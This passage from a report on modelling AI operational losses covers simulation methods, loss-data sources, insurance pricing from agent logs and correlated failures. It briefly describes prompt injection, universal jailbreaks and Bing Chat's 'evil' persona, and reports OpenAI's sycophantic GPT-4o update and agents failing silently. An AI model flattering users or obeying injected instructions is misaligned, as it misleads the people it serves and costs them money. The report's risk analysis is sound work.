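Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, gives the error of a simulated VaR. It shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated years, so halving the error takes four times as many years. It also grows as losses near the VaR become sparser, which is why extreme levels are so hard to pin down. Only one simulated year in a thousand lies beyond the 99.9% VaR, and those few years are far apart. For the company's severe events, the approximate standard errors are:

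| Simulated years | Years beyond the 99.9% VaR | Standard error of the 99% VaR | Standard error of the 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $1.8 million | $15 million |
| 100,000 | 100 | $0.6 million | $5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |

Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 simulated years for the 99.9% level. An analyst can estimate the error from the sorted list of losses. With 100,000 years, the true 99.9% VaR lies between the 99,880th and 99,920th losses with about 95% confidence. If those two losses are too far apart for the decision, the simulation needs more years.

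Simulating too few years can lead analysts to worse mistakes than a wide margin of error. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates the cost of lost productivity, fines and judgments with only 1,000 runs. Because the results were unstable at both ends, it discards everything below the 10th and above the 90th percentile, then reports a "95%" worst loss of $81,589 from what remains. The 90th percentile of the full simulation was $87,879, so more than 10% of the simulated years cost more than the "95%" figure. More runs would have stabilized the results without discarding the costliest years.

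### Calculating the total without random numbers

Panjer's recursion, which the actuary Harry Panjer published in 1981, produces the same distribution without any random draws. The analyst rounds every possible cost to a multiple of some unit, such as $1 million. Let *f*<sub>*j*</sub> be the chance that one event costs *j* units and *h*<sub>*n*</sub> the chance that the whole year costs *n* units. For Poisson frequency, if every event costs at least one unit, the chance of a year without losses is *h*<sub>0</sub> = *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, and every later value follows from the earlier ones:

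*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = (λ/*n*) × (1 × *f*<sub>1</sub> × *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + 2 × *f*<sub>2</sub> × *h*<sub>*n*−2</sub> + … + *n* × *f*<sub>*n*</sub> × *h*<sub>0</sub>)

The formula works by splitting a year's total loss among the events that make it up. An event of size *j* belongs to a year with total loss *n* if the year's other losses add up to *n* − *j*. In such years, the contributions from events of every size must add up to *n*.

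Suppose λ is 1 and an event costs $1 million with a 60% chance, $2 million with a 30% chance and $3 million with a 10% chance. Then:

- *h*<sub>0</sub> = *e*<sup>−1</sup> = 0.368
- *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = ½ × (0.6 × 0.221 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.368) = 0.177
- *h*<sub>3</sub> = ⅓ × (0.6 × 0.177 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.221 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.116

The company would lose at most $3 million in 88% of years. The cumulative probability first passes 99% at $7 million, which is the 99% VaR.

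The only error comes from rounding the costs, and the analyst can bound it by rounding every cost up and then every cost down. In Shevchenko's example, with 100 events a year and a unit of $1, these two calculations put the 99.9% VaR between $5,811 and $5,914, and rounding to the nearest unit gave $5,849. The recursion also works for the binomial and negative binomial distributions, but it slows down when the unit is small compared with the total.

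A third method uses the Fourier transform, which turns the addition of random costs into multiplication. Shevchenko compared all three methods on a laptop, using lognormal costs with a sigma of 2. With ten events a year on average, the Fourier method took 0.19 seconds and the recursion 8.5 seconds to reach the same 99.9% VaR. Simulating ten million years took almost four minutes and left a standard error of about 0.5%. With 1,000 events a year, the recursion took 3.6 hours and the Fourier method 8 seconds. *Natural Disaster In Canada (2024)* (2025) uses the Fourier method to estimate yearly disaster losses, with Poisson frequency and generalized Pareto severity for each type of disaster. *GEMAct* (2023), an open-source Python package, includes all three methods.

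Simulation can easily handle several risks that depend on each other, which Shevchenko calls problematic for the other two methods. A company whose systems share a model will probably need simulation for the final total, and can use the faster methods to check individual cells.

### One big loss

When severity has a heavy tail, as it does under a lognormal distribution or a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ above 0, a year of extreme losses usually results from one extreme event. The chance that the sum of several such costs exceeds a very high amount is almost the same as the chance that the largest one does.

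Böcker and Klüppelberg turn this into a formula that needs no simulation, the single-loss approximation. If the company expects λ events a year, the chance that the yearly loss exceeds a very large amount is roughly λ times the chance that one event does. The VaR at level κ is therefore roughly the cost that a single event exceeds with probability (1 − κ)/λ. For lognormal costs, this is

VaR ≈ median × *e*<sup>σ*z*</sup>

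where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability (1 − κ)/λ.

The company expects one severe event a year, so the 99% VaR is the cost that 1% of events exceed. At this level, *z* is 2.326, so the VaR is $1 million × *e*<sup>1.5 × 2.326</sup>, or about $33 million. At the 99.9% level, *z* is 3.090 and the VaR is about $103 million. In half of all years, the company would lose less than about $0.5 million to severe events, and in 37% it would lose nothing to them.

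Both VaR figures are slightly too low because the formula ignores the year's other events. Calculating the distribution numerically gives about $36 million and $107 million. The simplest correction is to add the expected loss of $3 million to each approximate figure. *Operational VAR: meaningful means* (Böcker and Sprittulla, 2006) refined the formula for costs with a finite average, which greatly reduced its error.

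The approximation gets worse as events become more frequent. This table compares its results with the accurate values Shevchenko calculated for lognormal costs with a sigma of 2. All amounts are 99.9% VaRs in multiples of the median cost.

| Average events a year | Single-loss approximation | Approximation plus expected loss | Accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104.9 | 105.6 | 105.4 |
| 10 | 1,699 | 1,773 | 1,779 |
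| 1,000 | 13,452 | 20,841 | 21,149 |

With 1,000 events a year, the uncorrected formula underestimates the VaR by more than a third, because the combined cost of the ordinary events is no longer small. It would be useless for the invoice system's 100 everyday errors of about $500 each, because a bad year there comes from many errors rather than one.

The formula can also be used to compare kinds of prevention. Halving the number of severe events would halve the expected loss but cut the approximate 99.9% VaR only from $103 million to $75 million, while halving the cost of every event would halve both. Frachot and colleagues found a similar pattern in Crédit Lyonnais's data, where the capital charge rose less than proportionally with the number of events. They add that errors in estimating frequency matter little for risks with occasional huge losses, but a great deal for risks with many small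 ones. Measures that stop a failure from growing, such as payment limits and quick shutdowns, should therefore reduce losses in the company's worst years more than measures that make failures somewhat rarer.

Everyday errors cost the company about $1 million a year, so its expected loss from everyday errors and severe events together is about $4.1 million. The ten invented years of records averaged $6 million. The difference could be luck, or the model could be leaving something out, such as mid-sized events. The yearly loss from severe events has a standard deviation of $9.5 million, so a ten-year average would typically miss the true average by about $3 million.

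### A grid for AI systems

Basel's event types would not help the company much, because most AI failures would land in two or three of them. A more useful grid for AI would have one row for each system and one column for each type of failure, chosen so that the events in a column have similar causes and similar costs. Five columns would cover most of what can go wrong:

- isolated errors, where the system gets single decisions wrong
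- faulty changes, such as a bad model update, prompt or data source
- manipulation by fraudsters or other attackers
- outages of the system or of a service it needs
- legal breaches, such as leaked personal data, discrimination or copied material

With 20 systems, this grid has 100 cells. The company expects only one severe event a year, so the average cell would have one every 100 years, which is too little data to estimate a separate distribution for each cell. Banks had the same problem with far more data, and Frachot and colleagues suggest estimating risk by event type across the whole bank, then dividing the result among business lines according to their exposure. Nearly half of the banks in the Basel Committee's survey used 20 categories or fewer, and only one used a single category for everything. The supervisors warned that a very coarse grid treats different risks as the same, while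 a very fine one makes the total hard to calculate.

The company could likewise estimate one severity distribution per column and then adjust the frequency for each system. The measure of exposure should fit the type of failure. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers measure usage directly, for example by the number of requests sent to a model or the amount of text it processes. Usage is a suitable measure for isolated errors, which become more frequent as the system makes more decisions. The frequency of faulty changes depends more on how often the company releases a new version, and the frequency of outages depends more on how many hours a system has to be available.

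The R-BED framework defines expected loss for one failure pathway, one unit of exposure and one configured system at a time, and requires analysts to disclose shared causes, heavy tails, underreporting and overlapping events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach to societal risks from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks. It builds a separate model for each scenario, fits distributions to the model's parameters and combines them by simulation. For the company, a cell that meets these requirements could look like the following example, which covers faulty changes to the invoice system and uses invented figures.

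| Entry | Invoice system, faulty changes |
|---|---|
| System version | Current supplier model, company prompt, two checks before payment |
| What counts as one event | All losses that undoing one change would have prevented |
| Exposure | 10 releases and 500,000 invoices a year |
| Frequency | Poisson, 0.02 severe events a year, or one release in 500 |
| Severity | Lognormal, median $1 million, sigma 1.5 |
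| Upper limit | $250 million, if every invoice in a year caused a $500 loss |
| Overlap | Fraud that exploits a faulty release counts here, not under manipulation |
| Evidence | Release records, tests with planted errors, outside incidents, expert judgment |
| Shared components | Language model, cloud service, supplier database |

The entries should be consistent with one another. A faulty release that makes 10% of invoices harmful costs about $68,000 a day, so the median loss of $1 million corresponds to about 15 days before anyone notices, which is plausible. A $33 million loss would take 16 months at that rate, which is implausible unless the release also affected much larger payments or led to lawsuits. If the company can rule those out, it should lower the sigma or the upper limit for this cell.

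To get the total, the company simulates every cell for the same year, adds up the losses and repeats this many times. If the cells are independent, it can draw each one's loss separately. Separate draws would be wrong for the last row of the table, where all 20 systems would list the same language model.

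## Where can the numbers for AI losses come from?

The loss distribution approach needs a frequency and a severity for every cell of the grid, and a company that started using AI agents two years ago has little history from which to estimate them. Its own records cover ordinary errors well but contain few severe events. Other organizations' cases show what severe events cost, but rarely how often they happen. Experts and tests can cover systems with no history, but someone still has to convert the judgments or test scores into dollars.

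### The company's own records and near misses

A company's own losses are the most relevant evidence because they come from its own systems, customers and checks. They are often sufficient for ordinary errors. In the invented example, the invoice system makes about 100 harmful errors a year, so if the errors are independent, one year of records gives the frequency to within about 20%. The company expects only one severe event a year across all 20 systems, so after ten years it would have about ten costs to fit a curve to, and by then it would probably have replaced every system several times.

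Recorded losses for recent years are also too low. Trout and colleagues point out that agents often fail silently, carrying on as normal while producing plausible but wrong output. Lawsuits can take months or years to resolve. Insurers set money aside for claims that have arisen but not yet been reported, and a company should make a similar allowance before it treats last year's losses as complete.

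Near misses, the errors that the checks catch, are far more numerous than losses. The invoice system's checks stop about 4,900 errors a year, or 94 a week, while about two a week get through and do harm. If a model update doubled the error rate, the company would see the change in its near misses within a week, long before it could be sure that harmful errors had risen from two a week to four. A fall in near misses is harder to interpret, because it could mean the system makes fewer errors or the checks miss more of them. The company could find out which by planting known errors. Near misses also give no direct evidence of what an error costs once it gets through.

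Trout and colleagues suggest recording the model version, the root cause, the start and end dates, the estimated loss and any surviving logs for each incident. The dates show how long a faulty release ran, and analysts can use the model version to tell which losses are still relevant to the current system.

### Public incidents and the missing denominator

The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies on news coverage and volunteers' submissions. Trout and colleagues treat its count as a minimum, and note that public databases rarely, if ever, include exact costs. These databases also lack a denominator, the number of systems or decisions that could have gone wrong. Ten reported failures of refund chatbots would mean a rate of 1% among 1,000 chatbots but 0.01% among 100,000, and nobody knows how many there are. Media attention also distorts the count, because reporters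 may cover a mistake one year and ignore it the next, once it has become routine.

Collections of public incidents are better for finding kinds of failure that an analyst has overlooked than for estimating how often failures happen. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to price insurance for AI agents and check their list of loss types against 10,037 public cybersecurity incidents. All but one fitted at least one type. They state that this supports the list but does not show how often AI agents fail.

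Trout and colleagues tried to get around the missing denominator with an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They could not count all AI incidents or all AI use, so they compared how fast each had grown between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- OpenAI's published figures on complaints, moderation and reports of child abuse material
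- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and the same kind of reports
- 173 lawsuits, from a database that mostly covers the United States

The usage index averages the number of people using Google's Gemini, the number using ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. Where the data allowed, Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. They repeated the calculation leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only companies' disclosures in the incident index, and those have little data for 2023.

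The paper calls its result directional but not definitive. Three yearly data points cannot establish a trend. The incident index mixes harm that happened, harm that moderators prevented and allegations in court, while the usage index mostly reflects consumers rather than businesses. Companies have reasons to hide their failures, and the paper suggests that underreporting grows as AI becomes routine. Underreporting could account for the entire 80% decline, since a fivefold fall in the share of incidents that become public would produce it with no improvement in the systems. In the only comparison within one provider, OpenAI's moderation figures grew almost as fast as ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025, and the ratio fell by just 12.5%. But OpenAI's growing effort to detect abuse may have raised its count.

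The index is a weak reason for the company not to use error rates from 2023 in a current model. The company cannot get a frequency from it, and it measures incidents rather than dollars. Even taken at face value, it implies that the number of incidents almost quadrupled, because use grew much faster than the rate fell.

A better denominator would come from organizations that reported both their losses and the number of systems they ran. Insurers have pooled data before. American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists started collecting confidential claims after premiums rose in the 1970s and used them to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues want a similar pool for AI, but expect insurers to hold back data that might give them an edge in pricing.

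### Borrowing costs from other losses and from courts

Data from outside AI is more useful for estimating the cost of AI losses than their frequency. A duplicate payment costs the same whether a clerk or an AI system made it, and Trout and colleagues argue that much the same is true of data breaches, copyright infringement, defamation and bad financial advice. A company can estimate these costs from decades of ordinary claims. It can also calculate the cost of its own responses. For example, Xu and colleagues calculate the cost of a human review from the minutes it takes, the reviewer's wage and overheads.

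Ordinary claims are a better guide to the cost of one harmful error than to the cost of a loss event, because a faulty AI system can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Court awards have the same limitation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after the airline's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. If the chatbot had given 10,000 customers the same answer and each had won the same amount, the loss event would have cost about C$8.1 million.

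Court records are also a skewed sample. Many disputes end in private settlements, and a plaintiff's demand is only an allegation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature and says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of them. An analyst could use that figure for a severe scenario but should not record it as an observed loss. For fines, *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, by Luis Enríquez of the University of Lille, recommends studying how data protection regulators have punished past violations. Regulators do not yet have a comparable record under newer AI laws.

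Xu and colleagues collected 31 public events with known or estimated costs, most of which did not involve AI. The most expensive was the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, at $2.3 billion. These amounts are uncertain. The Change Healthcare figure is a company projection, and the $500 million for Delta Air Lines' disruption after a faulty CrowdStrike software update is the airline's disputed claim. Xu and colleagues list Knight Capital's trading loss as $460 million, while other accounts put it at $440 million. They use the events only to check that the costs they assume are on a plausible scale. Fitting a severity distribution to such a list would greatly exaggerate the cost of ordinary events, because expensive failures are the ones that become well known.

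### Asking experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of AI risk must rely heavily on experts, because many of the risks have little or no historical precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a detailed procedure for estimating losses from AI. It covers cyberattacks by criminals and governments who use AI, but a company could adapt it to its own cells. The method splits yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Analysts first use past cases and statistics to estimate these numbers for a world without AI. They then ask experts how each number would change if attackers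 had a model that could solve a particular test task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve of risk against test performance.

For each question, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. The analysts simulate the total loss from the second answers. In each run, they draw every value from a single expert, so that a pessimist's frequency estimates are combined with that pessimist's cost estimates. Mixing experts within a run would understate their disagreement about the total.

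Because one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, the researchers also tried having language models play five cybersecurity specialists. The models' estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but there is too little data on actual damage from AI to tell which group was right. To check human review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the check involved only one person. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios, with nine experts estimating the effect of AI and one reviewing all the language models' estimates.

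Ranges of this kind can badly underestimate severe losses. Suppose an expert says that a severe event at the company would cost between $200,000 and $10 million, most likely $1 million. A common choice for such answers is the PERT distribution, a smooth curve between the two ends whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In this case the average is $2.4 million, fairly close to the $3.08 million in the company's invented model. But if the ends of the curve are the expert's limits, no event can cost more than $10 million, whereas in the company's model one event in 16 costs more than that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its ranges describe how unsure experts are about an average, rather than how much individual events vary, so it probably understates risk when severity has a heavy tail. It recommends modeling extreme losses separately.

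Enríquez's paper uses the same kind of range without basing it on expert estimates or data. Its example, an attack that corrupts the data of a biased hiring system, assumes 1 to 10 attacks a year, $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity per attack, and a 60% to 100% chance of fines and judgments costing $4,000 to $14,000. The averages under the PERT formula are 5.17 attacks, $4,167, 80% and $8,333. Combining them gives an average loss of $55,972 a year, if almost every attack succeeds, as the example's other inputs imply. The paper's simulation gave $55,884. It also produced a spread of possible annual losses, but the assumptions determined the result. Changing the most likely number of attacks from 5 to 2 would cut the average loss by almost 40%, and the example gives no reason to prefer either number.

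### Combining the sources

Basel II required banks that built their own models to use internal losses, external losses, experts' scenarios and information about their business and controls. Shevchenko's review of the loss distribution approach discusses Bayesian inference as a way to combine these sources. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and updates it as new losses are recorded.

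For frequency, the usual pairing is a Poisson distribution for the number of events and a gamma distribution for the unknown rate. The gamma distribution has two parameters, which work like a number of events, *a*, and a number of system-years in which they happened, *b*. One system running for one year is a system-year. The estimated rate is *a*/*b*. If the company then sees *k* events in *t* system-years, the new estimate is

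(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose the company has run its 20 systems for two years, or 40 system-years, and had one severe event. An industry pool contains two events in 30 comparable system-years. Internal experts think one event every ten system-years is likely, and the company gives their opinion the same weight as ten system-years of data. All these figures are invented.

| Source | Severe events | System-years | Events a year for 20 systems |
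|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pool | 2 | 30 | 1.3 |
| Experts | 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Prior (pool and experts together) | 3 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Company's own records | 1 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Updated estimate | 4 | 80 | 1.0 |

The updated estimate is 4/80, or 0.05 severe events per system-year, the rate used for the company so far. The company's own records narrowed the 90% range for all 20 systems from about 0.4–3.1 severe events a year to about 0.3–1.9. If the company had seen no severe events, the estimate for all 20 systems would have been 0.75 a year rather than zero.

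The rate is still uncertain, and averaging over its possible values gives a negative binomial count with a variance of 1.25 instead of the Poisson's 1. An analyst who uses a fixed rate of 1 therefore simulates too few bad years.

The result depends on how much weight each source gets. If the industry pool contained 20 events in 300 system-years, its rate would be the same, but the company's own experience would barely affect the updated estimate, which would be about 1.26 events a year. Giving the industry data that much weight would be appropriate only if the other companies' systems resembled the company's own. As with pooled tests, the calculation also assumes that the 20 systems fail independently.

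A change of model weakens the older evidence. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model and the company decides to give its past experience half the weight. Its one event in 40 system-years would then count as half an event in 20, and the estimate would rise to 1.17 events a year, with a 90% range of about 0.4 to 2.3. The estimate would move back toward the pool and the experts because the company's two fairly quiet years would count for less. The one-half weight is a judgment, and the company should test other weights. Analysts can update severity in a similar way, starting from the median cost in outside claims and moving toward the company's own median as its events accumulate.

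### Estimating losses from an agent's log

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer cannot price an AI agent from the model alone, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and very expensive for another. They price each task using its trace (the log of the agent's actions) and what the customer has at stake.

The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the harm. The first score multiplies the others, so reading a file, which scores zero for this, adds no risk. A formula converts the scores for the whole log into a chance of failure. The method then multiplies that chance by the cost of a failure for that type of customer, after adjusting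 for the policy's terms.

In one worked example, an agent repairs code and then updates a company's live database without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure is 4.7% while the agent only reads files, 5.9% after it edits the code and 22.6% after it changes the database. The log determines when the estimate jumps, but the estimate's size depends on constants in the formula, which is why it is 4.7% even before the agent has changed anything. With $29,200 at stake and a final estimate of 22.1%, the expected loss is $6,453, and an extra charge for severe outcomes brings the suggested premium to $12,324.

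The main pricing result comes from a simulation of 25,000 tasks. Charging every customer of a product the same price missed the correct price by an average of $17,700, while pricing from the log missed by $569. But the simulator drew a hidden chance of failure for each task and used it both to calculate the correct price and, with some noise added, to generate the log's risk scores. The pricing method could therefore recover information the simulator had put into the log. The rank correlation between the estimated and true chances of failure was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect match.

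Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs reached about 68%. These tests measured whether the agent completed its task, so they do not show how well the score predicts financial loss.

Xu and colleagues also had experts review the labels on 300 real logs, and the experts left 295 unchanged. They fully accepted the explanation of the loss in only 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues write that the review supports the labels but not the dollar amounts, and ask readers to use the results to compare policies rather than set final prices. In one such comparison, on 1,000 real coding logs, reviewing the 18.8% of tasks that the method flagged reduced the average loss in the worst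 5% of tasks to $3,069. Reviewing every task that used a dangerous type of tool covered 25.7% of tasks and left that average at $5,018. The ranking of the two policies may hold even if the assumed costs are wrong. However, only 41 of the 1,000 logs represented financial customers, who have the most to lose.

| Study | Measured | Judged or assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Agents' actions in 1,000 real coding logs | Value at stake, cost of a failure, chance of failure, effect of a review | Average pricing error of $569 instead of $17,700, in simulation |
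| *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* | Some past attack rates and costs, models' test scores | How each test score changes the frequency, success and damage of attacks | A way to estimate yearly damage from cyberattacks |
| *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* | None of the loss inputs | All frequencies, probabilities and costs | Average yearly loss of $55,884 |

### When can a test score replace loss records?

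Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should not wait until they have enough claims to build reliable loss tables. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so a table built from past claims describes outdated systems. Tests measure the current system, and can distinguish between two products that use the same model with different instructions and safeguards. Their proposed premium formula takes the probability of a loss from ordinary performance tests, and its severity from claims and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They cite nuclear power, where insurers set accurate prices by the 1970s with very little loss data. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market.

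Their argument is convincing for frequency. A new model can immediately change an error rate, and a company can rerun its tests before switching. Cost estimates stay accurate for longer, because a duplicate payment or a leaked customer record costs about as much after a model update as before it. But severity changes when a company gives its systems more to do. Trout and colleagues observe that the worst known incidents have grown from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A company that raises an agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $100,000 should revise its severity estimate even if the model stays the same.

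A test score predicts losses directly when the test counts the same harmful errors that cost the company money, on realistic cases and with the usual checks in place. A rate of 0.02% on representative invoices translates into 100 harmful errors a year, or $50,000. Scores on a general benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, can't be converted into losses this way. A model that scores 90% on one may be worse at reading this company's invoices than a model that scores 85%. Trout and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to compare models and spot trends, not to price a specific system.

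Scores that do not count losses must be converted into loss estimates, and calibrating that conversion takes loss data. American fire insurers, for example, use a rating of up to 105.5 points for each community's fire service. The rating descends from a schedule published in 1915, so insurers have had a century of fires to compare with such ratings. AI insurers have no comparable record. Trout and colleagues propose tests as a substitute for loss data, and they expect the early years of testing to reveal which tests predict losses best. Until some loss data is available for that comparison, nobody can rely on the tests.

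Converting scores also fails when a score means different things in different tasks. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents' failures tend to involve risky actions, while customer-service agents can fail by doing too little, for example when a policy stops them from acting. A risk score calibrated on coding logs could therefore rank the company's refund systems in the wrong order.

A company could check a score's predictions faster when the losses happen more often. Suppose a test suggests that one version of the invoice system will make 50 harmful errors a year instead of 100. If errors are independent, a year of records would almost certainly show the difference. Now suppose a score identifies 20 systems with half the usual rate of severe events. Over ten years, an ordinary group of 20 would have ten severe events on average and the safer group five, but the safer group would still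 have at least as many as the ordinary one about 12% of the time. Ten years is also 30 of the four-month doublings that Trout and colleagues describe, so by then the systems in use would be nothing like the ones that were scored.

Red teaming can show that a harmful outcome is possible but cannot rule one out, so it is weaker evidence on severity than Trout and colleagues suggest. They write that it bounds the upper end of possible losses, since a system that will not make unauthorized payments under sustained attack has a smaller worst case. If testers trick an agent into paying out $100,000, the worst case is at least $100,000. An agent that resists them may still give in to a more patient or inventive attacker, and Trout and colleagues note that a refusal on the first attempt often weakens by the tenth. A payment limit that the agent cannot change is a firmer bound because it works regardless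 of how the model behaves.

When a model changes, the company can also use tests to adjust its loss records instead of replacing them. Before a switch, it could run the old and new models on the same 3,000 invoices. If the old one made 30 errors and the new one 15, the company could halve its estimated frequency of isolated errors, provided that the checks caught the new model's errors as often as the old one's. The test did not measure faulty changes or outages, so the company should not halve its estimates for those.

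## Why do separate AI systems fail at the same time?

The invented company's forecast of one severe event a year is based on the assumption that each of its 20 systems fails for its own reasons. Trout and colleagues describe three ways the systems could fail together. A single point of failure is one component that many systems need. A common trigger, which they call correlation risk, is an outside event, such as a court ruling, that raises losses at systems with no component in common. Spread, which they call systemic risk, happens when one system's failure causes the failure of another it interacts with. A second supplier can remove a single point of failure, and cutting a connection between two systems can stop spread, but neither protects a company from a change in the law.

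### One component under many systems

Outages are the most visible example. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models (Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Mythos) all returned more errors than usual. The problem lasted 78 minutes and also affected the programming interface that other companies' systems use, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The invented company's systems together make about 1,140 decisions an hour, so a 78-minute outage would delay about 1,500. Most of those could wait without much harm. People notice outages quickly, and a system that is down cannot approve a bad payment.

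A faulty update is more dangerous than an outage because the systems keep working. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial separately, but it believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and the few users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

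Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for up to five days. If the invented company's supplier released an update that made 10% of decisions harmful in all 20 systems for five days, the company would lose $1.4 million a day at $500 per harmful error. The total would be almost $7 million, seven times the median cost of its severe events.

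Companies that use a model through an API can often stay on one version and test a new one before switching. They lose this protection when the supplier retires the old version. Trout and colleagues note that the risks of many businesses can then change at once.

OpenAI's quick repair also shows the reach of a shared prompt, since a single edit changed the model's behavior for users everywhere. Inside a company, an edit to a template for customer replies changes every system that uses the template, so a careless edit affects all of them as quickly as a good one does.

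Answers can also get worse without any planned change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell these reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. A company using Claude that counted its own near misses might have noticed sooner if the bugs affected enough of its work.

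Other shared components connect the model to the company's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI models with tools and data. In April 2026, researchers at the security company OX Security described a weakness in its design that lets attackers run commands on any system with a vulnerable version (The Hacker News, 2026). The weakness is in the official development kits for every programming language that MCP supports, so developers who had never shared any code inherited it. Attackers could reach up to 200,000 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, though this figure does not measure losses. Anthropic declined to change the protocol because it considered the behavior expected.

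Attackers did compromise LiteLLM, a free program that gives developers one interface to many suppliers' models. It has over 97 million downloads a month, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*. On March 24, 2026, the attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that these versions stole passwords and access keys as soon as someone installed them. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that estimates of how long they were available range from 40 minutes to more than six hours, and that researchers think they may have exposed more than 2,500 organizations. A company might install a program like this so that it can change suppliers when one fails, but the program then becomes another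 component that its AI systems share.

Shared data can also make systems fail together. Trout and colleagues describe how, in early 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts when it searched the web during later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. In a company, a shared data source can make checks ineffective. If a fraudster changed a bank account number in the company's supplier database, the invoice system would propose a payment to the wrong account, and a check that compared the payment with the same database would approve it.

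### One event that hits unconnected systems

Language models share some weaknesses. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI system will read. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed such an attack without the user clicking anything. Trout and colleagues list attacks with a wider reach, such as universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards of many models, and hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. As of July 2026, they knew only of demonstrations of these attacks, none of which had lasted or caused a major loss.

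Attackers choose their targets, whereas accidents happen at random. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, a model becomes a more attractive target as more systems share it, if the attacker's gain grows with the number of systems and the cost of the attack does not. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and steals $10,000 from each of the company's systems. It would lose money against one system but bring in $200,000 against 20. Each system that the company builds on the same model can therefore increase the danger to the others.

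A court ruling can make many past decisions costly at once. Trout and colleagues note that the American market for liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine shifted in ways that insurers had not predicted. A legal change could affect AI systems in the same way. In the earlier example, the company's refund system wrongly refuses 2,000 requests for $50 refunds each year, which costs the company nothing. If a court let customers claim that money back for the past three years, the company would owe $300,000. Any other system that refused customers in the same way would add to the bill, even if it used a different supplier's model.

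### Failures that pass from agent to agent

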